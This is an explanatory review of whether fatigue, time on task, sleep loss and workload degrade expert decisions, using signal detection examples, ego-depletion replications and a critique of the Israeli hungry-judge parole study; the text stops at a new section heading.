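# Fatigue, workload and time of day in expert decisions

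## What does it mean for an expert's decisions to get worse?

Judges, radiologists, triage nurses, exam markers and people who score AI models' answers decide one case after another for hours. Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have long asked whether the hundredth decision of the day is as good as the first. Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, trace the question to radar operators in the Second World War, who began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare targets as time on a task increases the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause remains unsettled after more than 75 years of research.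 Decision fatigue is a broader and less well established hypothesis that making many decisions makes later ones worse, or pushes them toward easier or more conservative options.

"Fatigue" and "worse" are both loose words, and studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things under them.

### Four things that people call fatigue

The International Civil Aviation Organization's *cabin crew fatigue management* page defines fatigue broadly, as any loss of mental or physical capability that results from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, or workload. That suits a regulator who wants alert crews whatever the cause, but someone deciding whether to add a break, move a shift or cut a caseload needs to distinguish between these causes.

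Time on task is how long, or for how many cases, a person has worked since the last break. A session is an unbroken stretch of work between two breaks, and a shift is the whole period of work in one day or night, including breaks. Hours awake are counted from the last sleep. Hour of the day matters separately because the body clock raises and lowers alertness over roughly 24 hours. Workload is the number and difficulty of the cases an expert must decide in a given time. A radiologist reading her 150th image without a break at ten in the morning has a long time on task but few hours awake, while a nurse who has just started a night shift may have been awake for many hours but has little time on task.

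Hours awake, time on task and time of day tend to advance together over an ordinary working day, so separating their effects takes an unusual study design. In *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, Marando, Matthews and colleagues (2022) kept 21 volunteers awake for 62 hours and tested them in a driving simulator every eight hours. At 09:00 on the second day, after about 26 hours awake, the drivers averaged 21.8 crashes. At 17:00, after eight more hours awake, they averaged 7.5. Individuals differed enormously, but if only hours awake mattered, the afternoon result should have been worse. Performance also declined with time on task, as drivers wandered further from the centre of the lane in the second 15 minutes of each drive than in the first.

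Sleep researchers have a stricter method, forced desynchrony, in which volunteers live on artificial days so long or so short that the body clock cannot follow them. Researchers can then test each length of wakefulness at nearly every hour of the body's own day. Dijk (2026) reviews one such experiment in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*. Being awake for 25 hours did little harm to performance on a symbol-matching test at 22:00, when the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly. At 06:00, people did very badly after 20 to 25 hours awake but fairly well after 5 to 10. So the effects of time awake and time of day do not simply add, and a fixed penalty per waking hour cannot describe them. Few experts work after 25 hours awake, so we can infer little about an office afternoon from the size of these effects.

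The effect of workload is hard to isolate because a doctor with more patients also has more chances to make a questionable decision. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and looked for days with at least one questionable event, such as two prescriptions that counteract each other or a blood transfusion outside the guideline. The number of days worked in a row made no detectable difference, but each additional patient on the doctor's list raised the odds of such a day by 10.7%. About 77% of the days had no questionable event. If every patient carried the same fixed risk of one, going from 13 patients to 14 would by itself raise the odds by about 9%, which leaves little of the increase for overload to explain.

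Feeling tired is different from making worse decisions. In a small field study of 19 rail staff, *Effects of Occupational Fatigue on Cognitive Performance of Staff*, fatigue ratings on a ten-point scale rose from 2.2 before work to 6.4 after it on the first day, while accuracy on a logical reasoning test rose from 74.3% to 77.6%. Practice may have hidden some decline, and a study of 19 people cannot settle much, but a questionnaire about tiredness is no substitute for examining the decisions.

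### Four ways in which decisions can change

Some experts must say yes or no to each case, such as whether to recall a woman for further tests or flag an answer as faulty. Some cases contain a target (a cancer, a fault), but most do not. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of targets that the expert catches. Specificity is the share of cases without a target that the expert correctly clears. The false-alarm rate is the share of those cases that the expert wrongly flags, or one minus specificity.

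Signal detection theory explains both rates with one model. Every case gives the expert some amount of evidence for "yes". Cases with a target give more on average, but the amount varies, so cases with and without a target form two overlapping bell curves along the same line. The expert says yes to every case above a cut-off on that line. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The decision threshold, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks.

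d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means that the expert needs a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means that the expert says yes readily.

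Suppose a fresh expert catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the other cases. Late in the session, the same expert catches 69% and raises false alarms on 6.7%.

| | Fresh | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (z) | 84% (1.0) | 69% (0.5) |
| False-alarm rate (z) | 16% (−1.0) | 6.7% (−1.5) |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes decisions, if a tenth of cases are targets | 22.8% | 12.9% |
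| Overall accuracy, if a tenth of cases are targets | 84% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy, if half of cases are targets | 84% | 81% |

The expert can still tell the two kinds of case apart as well as before. Only the threshold has moved, and whether that raises or lowers accuracy depends on how common targets are. When targets are rare, most cases can produce a false alarm and few can produce a miss, so a stricter threshold gets more cases right.

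A miss and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount, but in medicine they are seldom equally bad. In a thousand cases, of which a hundred contain targets, the late expert misses 15 more targets than the fresh expert and raises 84 fewer false alarms. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the fresh expert, even though the fresh expert is less accurate.

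A colleague who does lose discrimination, by contrast, might catch 69% of targets late in the day, with false alarms on 31% of other cases. That colleague's d′ has halved, to 1. Both experts have the same hit rate late in the day, so a study that counted only hits could not distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this criticism of much of the vigilance literature in *Beyond detection rate*. Counting false alarms would distinguish the two experts, because false alarms increase when discrimination falls and decrease when the threshold tightens.

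That test fails when people hardly ever raise false alarms. A rate already near zero cannot visibly drop, so the formula attributes part of the lost hits to poorer discrimination. In the example above, if the false-alarm rate were stuck at its floor, a change in threshold alone would look like a loss of half a unit of d′. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes a supporting experiment by Thomson and colleagues. Participants watched a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group the researchers added animals without four legs, which tempted people into more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, they still found a stricter threshold but no loss of discrimination. Some classic findings of declining attention may therefore reflect growing caution instead.

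Experts can also become randomly inconsistent, giving different answers to the same case. Their performance then varies more, but they need not lean toward yes or no. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* describes an experiment with a fast button-pressing task in which rest pauses made people quicker on average. Rest sped up their slowest responses but not their fastest. Lapses of this sort also lower d′. If the fresh expert above tossed a coin on one case in ten and judged the rest as well as ever, measured d′ would drop from 2 to about 1.7. To distinguish lapses from a general decline in the ability to tell cases apart, a researcher has to show experts some of the same cases twice.

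The remaining change is less time per case, which is easy to record but does not by itself show that decisions got worse. Taylor Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. Average reading time fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds at the 200th woman, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Sensitivity did not change significantly and specificity improved, so the faster decisions were on balance more accurate.

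Taken literally, equal sensitivity with fewer false alarms means better discrimination. Taylor Phillips and colleagues lean toward a different explanation, that the experts became stricter about whom to recall. Experts who start out recalling women with the faintest signs can drop those recalls first and miss hardly any more cancers. Their model's estimate of cancers found fell from 7.1 to 6.4 per thousand women, but chance could produce a drop of that size, so either explanation remains possible.

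### A changed rate and a worse decision

A change in the share of yes decisions therefore doesn't by itself show that quality has fallen. In the worked example, the yes rate nearly halves while accuracy rises. A study needs some record of what the right decisions were to show that later decisions are worse.

A later, confirmed diagnosis is one such record. In the mammography study, a woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy proved it after her recall, or if symptoms led to its discovery within three years of screening. This standard misjudges some all-clears. It counts an all-clear as correct if a slow cancer surfaces in the fourth year, and as a miss if the tumour had barely begun to grow at screening but symptoms revealed it within three years. These errors have little to do with whether the expert read the image early or late in a session, so they should have a limited effect on that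 comparison.

When no outcome shows whether a decision was right, researchers can compare it with a reference answer from a panel of experts, who preferably work without hurry and without knowing when the original decision was made. The reliability of this comparison depends on the panel's judgment. Forecasts are easier to assess because they can be checked against what happened. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, which found that accuracy declined as an analyst issued more forecasts in a day.

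Many well-known studies do not measure whether the decisions were correct. A famous study found that judges granted parole more often after a food break, but a parole rate does not show which prisoners should have gone free. The same limit applies to null results. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tired nurses on a Swedish medical helpline gave higher urgency ratings, or gave their own most common rating more often. It found neither. That is good evidence that the ratings held steady, but it does not show how many were correct.

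The decision fatigue hypothesis is also very hard to refute when there is no right answer. Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer recommendations for surgery and higher urgency ratings all as signs of decision fatigue, usually after seeing the data. To avoid this, they fixed their own predictions and analysis in a public protocol beforehand.

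### When the cases change and the expert does not

Even with perfect outcome data, a researcher can mistake a change in the cases for a change in the expert. Suppose the fresh expert of the worked example stays the same all day, with d′ at 2 and c at 0. If a fifth of the morning's cases contain targets and only a tenth of the afternoon's do, the expert says yes to 29.6% of cases in the morning and 22.8% in the afternoon. A researcher who saw only those rates might conclude that the expert was tired. This is confounding, a false link between hour and decision that arises because different cases come at different hours. It can easily happen, because clinics may book complicated patients early and an image reader may put a difficult case aside for the end.

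Putting cases in random order removes the problem. Cases in fifth place and cases in 150th place then differ only by chance, and those differences average out over thousands of sessions. Hardly any workplace randomizes the order, so researchers look for arrangements that come close.

The mammography data came from a trial in which two experts read mammograms from the same batch of women. In one arm, they read them in opposite orders, so the women at the end of one expert's list were at the start of the other's. Recall rates and reading times fell along the list for both experts, so differences between the women cannot explain the decline. A subtler problem is that the experts chose how long to read. Only those who read long sessions contribute to the figures for the 200th case, and if they happen to be quick readers with low recall rates, the average falls along the session even if no individual's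 reading changes. Taylor Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length and still found the decline.

Callers with different complaints ring the Swedish helpline at different hours, and after exploring 203,100 earlier judgments Andersson and colleagues gave up on comparing times of day. Instead they compared nurses during the overlap between the morning and afternoon shifts. Calls go to the nurses on duty more or less at random, so a nurse near the end of her shift and a colleague who has just arrived face the same mix of callers at the same hour. The nurse on the morning shift has worked longer, but she has probably also been awake longer, so a difference between the two nurses' judgments would not have shown which kind of fatigue was responsible.

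## Why might decisions change over a session or a day?

If experts decide differently after several hours of work, the remedy depends on the cause. A short break should help someone whose attention has declined, but it will do little for someone who has been awake since the previous evening. A bonus might help an expert who has lost interest. An expert who is still getting used to the day's cases may just need to keep going. Psychologists and economists have proposed all of these causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

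### Ego depletion

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that gets used up. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced ego depletion in 1998. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat near fresh chocolate cookies, but some were allowed to eat only radishes. Those students then gave up sooner on puzzles they didn't know were unsolvable. *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, a 2007 summary by the theory's originators, compares self-control to a muscle that tires, names blood glucose as part of its energy supply and applies the theory to making choices. If that is right, a judge who has made many hard choices has less self-control left for the next one and should drift toward the easiest option.

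In hundreds of experiments, one group did a task that demanded self-control while another did an easy version, and then both groups did a second demanding task. Researchers express the gap between the groups on the second task as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. In the first big meta-analysis, which pooled 198 of these comparisons, d was 0.62. With a gap that size, a random member of the group that started with the harder task would do worse than a random member of the other group about 67% of the time.

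But small studies are often published only when they find large effects. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that when Carter and McCullough corrected the meta-analysis for this bias, the effect disappeared. Their method uses the published results to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find.

Such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, so new experiments with a plan published in advance are better evidence. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people, who did a letter-crossing task and then a test of ignoring distracting information. They found a d of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. If that estimate is right, a depleted person would do worse than an undepleted one 51% of the time, a gap that chance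 could easily produce.

Defenders of the theory objected that few earlier studies had used this task. A commentator in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* pointed out that anyone can find such faults once the result is in. Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's leading proponents, then organized a test that met the objection, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Her team asked specialists to nominate tasks that suited the theory, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants spent five minutes writing a story, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. In the others, participants crossed out letters under a simple or complicated rule and then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible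 to trace.

The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.3, a size the researchers had specified beforehand. The researchers excluded 30% of participants under their rules for unusable data. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and statistically significant, so Baumeister calls the outcome mixed in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*. Even if an effect of 0.08 is real, it is too small to matter much in a courtroom or a clinic.

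Baumeister's better argument is that most failed replications never depleted their participants. In the experiment by Vohs and colleagues, the hard tasks felt far more effortful than the easy ones (d = 1.64) but left people only slightly more tired (d = 0.24). Writing without the letters A and N felt especially effortful, yet it had no detectable effect on the estimates participants made afterwards (d = 0.01), so a few minutes of very hard work is apparently not enough to deplete people.

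Longer work seems to have a larger effect. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, first had people name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour, 256 times, and found a d of 0.10 across 12 laboratories. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, then had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task, looking away from a flash that drew their eyes. Afterwards they did worse on a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, d was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. At that size, a depleted person does worse than someone who isn't depleted about 59% of the time.

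Baumeister thinks the new result should settle the matter in the theory's favour. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the result convincing but argues that half an hour of intense concentration produces ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. The original theory held that brief acts of self-control drain a special resource, distinct from tiredness. Inzlicht also argues that most of the thousand or so earlier studies used manipulations too weak to show anything, so researchers would have to test each of their claims again.

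The two sides are now closer than their papers' titles suggest. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) had already given up the idea that the brain runs out of fuel, and meta-analyses have cast doubt on the role of glucose, as *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes. Baumeister now holds that people conserve their remaining energy. He points out that a good incentive restores a depleted person's performance but leaves them more tired afterwards. Inzlicht holds that tired people become less willing, rather than less able, to make an effort. On either view, long and demanding work can impair performance on later work, and a good enough reason to try can offset the harm. Neither view offers much support for the popular idea that each decision, however small, uses up a little willpower. None of the large replications measured expert decisions.

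### Vigilance, overload and underload

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar monitoring in the laboratory. Taylor Phillips and colleagues describe how air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two steps at once instead of one. They performed worse after the first 30 minutes, which led to a recommendation to limit such monitoring to half an hour at a time.

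Psychologists have offered two opposite explanations. The overload explanation is that constant attention uses mental capacity faster than the observer can recover it. The underload explanation is that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Both predict more misses and slower responses as time goes on, and that a break will help. They differ over workload, because harder or more frequent cases should exhaust an overloaded observer sooner but might keep a bored one attentive.

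In laboratory experiments, the decline is largest when events come quickly or when observers must compare each event with a standard held in memory. This favours the overload explanation, but not decisively, because a rapid stream of near-identical events is also monotonous. Both explanations can apply to the same person, such as an image reader with a long list of images that nearly all look normal.

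It is less clear how far this applies to experts. Mackworth's signal vanished at once and the observer had no control over when it came, whereas an X-ray or an exam script remains available until the expert has finished with it. Taylor Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four, before their own, that had looked for it in real work. One found the wartime decline among radar operators. A later one, which mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic and tested 16 operators, found no decline.

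### Effort as a cost

In 2013, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed an explanation for why tired people usually choose not to perform well, even if they still can for a reward. They suggested that the feeling of effort reflects an opportunity cost. Demanding mental processes can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using them on one task means not using them on others. The task feels harder as the alternatives become more attractive. A marker may be as capable on the eightieth script as on the first, but reading one more script carefully has become less valuable compared with checking messages or planning dinner.

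The opportunity-cost explanation predicts that performance depends on the surroundings as well as the hours worked. Performance should fall faster with a phone on the desk, and it should recover when the stakes rise, even without rest. A theory in which people conserve a resource also allows a reward to restore performance, so performance after the reward is a better test of the two theories. Someone who has drawn on a reserve should then do worse than someone who was never offered a reward, while a pure opportunity-cost theory gives no reason to expect that.

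The direct evidence on motivation is mixed. In the experiment by Vohs and colleagues, people who had done the hard task said they were as motivated for the next one as everyone else, which goes against Inzlicht and Schmeichel's motivational theory. But those people were hardly tired. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 686 participants, used a much more demanding first task. The researchers analysed the second task with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches one of two boundaries, each corresponding to an answer. After the demanding task the boundaries were closer together, so people settled for less evidence before answering.

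That kind of caution is separate from the decision threshold. An expert with close boundaries decides quickly and makes more mistakes of both types. A strict threshold instead makes the expert require more evidence for a yes than for a no, and may not change how long the decision takes.

Economists have a more precise version of the idea that thinking is costly. In rational inattention theory, a person weighs the benefit of more information against the mental cost of getting it and stops when more is no longer worth the trouble. In the standard form of the theory, the probability of saying yes to a particular case is

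P(yes | case) = P(yes)·e^(u₁/λ) ÷ [P(yes)·e^(u₁/λ) + P(no)·e^(u₀/λ)]

Here P(yes) and P(no) are the shares of yes and no answers that the expert gives over all cases, u₁ and u₀ are the payoffs from saying yes and no to this case, and λ is the cost of information. The expert nearly always gives the answer with the better payoff when λ is very small. When λ is very large, both exponentials are close to 1, so the expert says yes at about the same rate whatever the case. The theory represents fatigue as an increase in λ, so tired experts would rely less on the case in front of them and more on what they expected beforehand.

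This pull can be strong. Suppose a fifth of cases contain a target, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At a λ of 0.34, the expert studies each case until 95% sure either way. A target is then present in 95% of the cases answered yes and 5% of those answered no. Together these must make up a fifth of all cases, so if x is the share of yes answers, 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.2, and x is 16.7%. If fatigue raises λ by about a third, the expert stops at 90% sure, and the share of yes answers falls to 12.5%.

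The hit rate falls from 79% to 56%, while false alarms rise from 1.0% to 1.6%. The expert therefore discriminates less well (d′ falls from 3.1 to 2.3) and is stricter about reporting a target (c rises from 0.75 to 1.0). If fatigue makes looking so burdensome that the expert will accept 80% certainty, there is no point in looking at all, because the expert is already 80% sure that any given case has no target.

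The direction of the change depends on which answer is more common. A tired expert should say "no" more often where targets are rare, and "yes" more often where most cases deserve it. This makes the theory easier to test than a general claim that tired people choose the easy option, provided that researchers know what the expert expects. Andersson and colleagues, whose study of the Swedish helpline had a null result, used each nurse's most common rating as a stand-in for those expectations. They did not predict whether fatigue would make calls longer or shorter, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or take longer to absorb each answer.

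### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed the two-process model of sleep in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds with time awake and falls during sleep. The other is the daily body clock, which runs regardless of when a person last slept. The model does not include the number of decisions a person has made.

On an ordinary day, sleep pressure grows from morning to evening, but the body clock promotes wakefulness more and more strongly over the same hours, so alertness stays fairly steady. At night, the clock's wake-promoting signal weakens just as sleep pressure nears its peak. The model therefore predicts little decline in alertness for a rested judge between ten in the morning and four in the afternoon, and a steep decline for a doctor toward the end of a night shift. The laboratory studies that Dijk reviewed support this broad pattern.

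Sleep pressure changes over hours, so it is a poor explanation for a decline within a single morning session. It is also a poor explanation for a recovery after a ten-minute coffee break, because resting while awake does not lower sleep pressure the way a nap can.

Long mental effort and sleepiness may share some of their biology. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) found that awake people who had worked for a long time on demanding tasks showed sleep-like activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for self-control. They also behaved more aggressively in economic games. Those games differ greatly from reading a scan or marking an essay, but the finding is a reason not to treat time on task and time awake as wholly separate causes.

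### Giving up the search

Someone looking for a tumour in an image has to decide both what counts as a tumour and when to stop looking. The multiple-decision model treats these as separate judgments. The expert selects one part of the image and reports a tumour if the evidence there reaches the decision threshold. Otherwise, the expert moves on to another part, and the urge to stop grows. When that urge reaches the quitting threshold, the expert reports no tumour.

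Psychologists developed the model to explain why people miss so many targets when targets are rare. After a long run of empty images, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. They can still tell a target from a harmless spot as well as before. Taylor Phillips and colleagues propose that time on task has the same two effects, which would fit their finding that experts read mammograms faster and recalled fewer women as the session went on.

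The two thresholds produce different errors. An expert with a strict decision threshold looks at a faint tumour and dismisses it, while one with a low quitting threshold stops searching before looking at it. Suppose an image has ten regions. When an expert inspects a region, they recognize a target 84% of the time if one is present and wrongly flag a harmless region 1.7% of the time. If the expert inspects all ten regions, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate for the whole image is 16%. If the expert stops after eight regions picked at random, the hit rate drops to 67% and the false-alarm rate to 13%.

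For the image as a whole, d′ has fallen from 2.0 to 1.6, although the expert judges each region as well as before. So measured discrimination may fall because the expert stopped looking early, not because their perception or judgment got worse. A record of where the expert looked could distinguish the two explanations.

Real experts do not search at random, which should make stopping early less harmful than in this example. Taylor Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal. If that first impression leads them straight to the most suspicious regions, skipping the others usually does little harm.

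### Reasons to improve

Experts may also get better as they go, because they need a few cases to settle into the task, find the right pace and recall what a borderline case looks like. This kind of warm-up should bring quick gains that soon level off.

They can also adjust to the day's cases. In signal detection theory, the threshold that gives the fewest errors depends on p, the share of cases that contain a target:

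best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

With a d′ of 2 and targets in a tenth of cases, the best c is about 1.1 if misses and false alarms are equally bad. An expert who begins the day at 0, perhaps because the previous batch had many more targets, would make fewer mistakes by becoming stricter. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0, and becoming stricter does harm.

Motivation is likely to be higher at work than in the laboratory, where participants know that a missed signal will not cost lives. Experts can often set their own pace as well. In one airport study that Taylor Phillips and colleagues discuss, some X-ray screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while others could stop whenever they wished, up to a limit of 60 minutes. Both groups caught a similar share of simulated threats, and screeners felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop. Performance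 did decline when images came at a high rate. The study had only 22 screeners and could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that control over the pace protects performance only when screeners have enough time to use it.

Warming up and adjusting to the batch work against fatigue, so steady performance over a session may hide a decline and an improvement of about the same size. Breaks offer a way to separate the two. If experts are tired, they should do better just after a break than just before it. If they had been warming up or adjusting to the batch, they should lose part of that gain after a break.

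The table below gives the predictions for work in which most cases contain no target. "Unclear" means the theory does not predict a direction.

| Proposed cause | Accuracy over time | Threshold for yes | Speed | Effect of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Falls after long effort | Unclear; toward the easier answer | Unclear | Restores performance |
| Overload | Falls, sooner under heavy workload | Unclear | Slower | Restores performance |
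| Underload | Falls as attention wanders | Unclear | Slower and more erratic | Helps, as does more varied work |
| Opportunity cost | Falls if other activities appeal more | Unclear; toward the easier answer | Usually faster | Helps, as do higher stakes |
| Rational inattention | Falls | Stricter | Unclear | Helps if thinking becomes less costly |
| Sleep pressure and body clock | Falls mainly at night or after long waking | Unclear | Slower, with lapses | Little, unless the person sleeps |
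| Multiple-decision model | More misses, fewer false alarms | Stricter | Faster | Resets both thresholds, at least in part |
| Warming up and adjusting to the cases | Rises, then levels off | Toward the best level for the batch | Faster | Undoes part of the gain |

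## Did hungry judges deny parole?

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue in real courts comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. This rate fell close to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Nobody measured the judges' hunger, but many people now call this pattern the hungry judge effect.

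### The original finding

The judges averaged about 22 years of experience, and their two parole boards handled about 40% of all parole requests in the country. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judge at each hearing. About 78% of the rulings concerned parole itself. The rest concerned other requests, such as a prisoner's transfer to another prison or the removal of a parolee's tracking device.

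A judge decided about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. The judge chose when to take two breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, which divided the day into three sessions. The snack came after about eight cases on average and lunch after another eleven, so the judge typically deliberated for only 45 to 70 minutes in each of the first two sessions. That is little time to get hungry, especially at the start of the day.

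The study's best-known graph shows the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session. Few sessions lasted long enough to reach the later positions, so Danziger and colleagues left out the last 5% of the data from each session. They note that over the first 80% of cases the drop is about 45 percentage points, not 65. They also compared the first three cases of every session with the last three, which doesn't depend on a few long sessions. This comparison covered men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison terms, divided into four groups by time served. Depending on the group, judges ruled favourably in 52% to 63% of the early cases and 9% to 27% of the late ones, though some groups were small. All eight judges were more lenient at the start of a session than at the end.

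The decline remained when the researchers allowed for differences between judges and for the seriousness of the crime, months served, earlier prison terms, rehabilitation plans, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Of these factors, only earlier prison terms and the lack of a rehabilitation plan consistently made a favourable ruling less likely.

Danziger and colleagues were fairly cautious about the cause. They speculated that repeated decisions tired the judges mentally, and that the judges then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. As evidence, they showed that favourable rulings took an average of 7.37 minutes, against 5.21 for unfavourable ones, and had written verdicts almost twice as long. They could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood restored the judges' leniency, because every break included a meal and nobody recorded mood. They also had no direct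 measure of mental fatigue.

When they entered both the number of cases decided and the time spent into the same analysis, only the number of cases still predicted the ruling. This hints that deciding cases is more tiring than sitting in court, but the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that their effects are hard to tell apart.

Nearly half of the rulings counted as "unfavourable" were postponements, usually for about a month. Of every 100 requests, the judges granted about 36, refused 33 and put off 31. A postponement keeps the prisoner in prison for the time being, but a judge may postpone a case because a document is missing, which is little evidence that she has become harsher.

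### The order of the cases

All of this depends on late cases being as strong as early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody could have arranged the order to produce the pattern. Judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. The order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. None of the 23 lawyers surveyed named the order of cases as an influence on parole, and 15 of 16 board members thought it made no difference. The prisoners before and after the breaks also had similar records. The crimes were slightly more serious in the first three cases of a session than in the last three, which should have made judges stricter early on.

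A few months later, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this account in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They re-examined the original data, collected 227 decisions from another 12 hearing days and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including three lawyers and a parole judge. The interviews suggested that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each session. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients, who could choose which to present first, started with their strongest cases.

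Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. They also said that too few prisoners shared a lawyer for the lawyers' choices to matter, and that the order of cases did not depend on the prison. The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds this reply unconvincing. Danziger's team knew the prison of origin for only five of their 50 days, and they did not report how much the effect shrank after they took lawyers into account.

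The order in which prisoners with and without lawyers were heard cannot by itself explain the whole drop in favourable rulings. If every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, favourable rulings would fall from 35% to 15% at the success rates that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found. Even this most extreme ordering produces a drop of only 20 points, while the original graph shows a drop of more than 60. The lawyers' habit of presenting strong cases first could add to the 20 points, but nobody has measured by how much.

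The objection still casts doubt on the claim that the order of cases was as good as random. If the order depended on when lawyers arrived, something else must have determined when prisoners without lawyers were heard. Controlling for the seriousness of the crime or the number of earlier sentences cannot fully correct for this, because these categories are rough and two prisoners in the same category may have very different chances of parole.

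### The size of the effect

Other critics thought the effect was simply too large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted the drop into the units that psychologists use for laboratory effects. Taking the fall as 65% to 5%, the odds of a favourable ruling go from 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, to 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The first figure is about 35 times the second. A standard formula turns an odds ratio into Cohen's d:

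d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π = ln(35) × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

On his blog in 2017, the psychologist Daniel Lakens compared the size of this effect to the height difference between young Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres. If hunger affected the mind that strongly, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate before lunch. In a large review of social psychology, he found effects of this size only for findings that are almost true by definition, such as that a jury usually reaches the verdict most of its members favoured at the start. He also pointed out that people tend to become sleepy after lunch, when these judges were supposedly refreshed. He concluded that psychologists should dismiss the finding unless someone can explain how such a large effect is possible.

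Laboratory research supports him. In the large replications of ego depletion, short tasks had almost no effect, and even half an hour or more of demanding work produced a d of only about 0.33. An effect of that size on parole rulings would lower a grant rate of 65% to about 50%. Parole hearings might well be more tiring than a laboratory task, but a drop to nearly zero would require an effect about six times as large.

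However, d = 1.96 describes the most extreme points on the graph, and the last of them are based on few rulings. The drop over the first 80% of cases, from 65% to about 20%, gives a d of 1.1, which is still very large for a psychological effect but less implausible.

Lakens's argument also has a gap, because Cohen's d measures a change against the spread of the cases, not against the judge's mental capacity. If most requests look like close calls to the judge, a small increase in strictness could turn many approvals into refusals without the judge being so impaired that driving before lunch would be dangerous. For approvals to drop from 65% to 5%, though, the judge's threshold for granting parole would have to rise by about two standard deviations of case strength. The judge would have to refuse nearly all the good candidates as well as the doubtful ones. The size of the drop is therefore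 a strong reason to look for another cause of at least part of it, but it doesn't show that fatigue had no effect.

### Does granting parole tire a judge?

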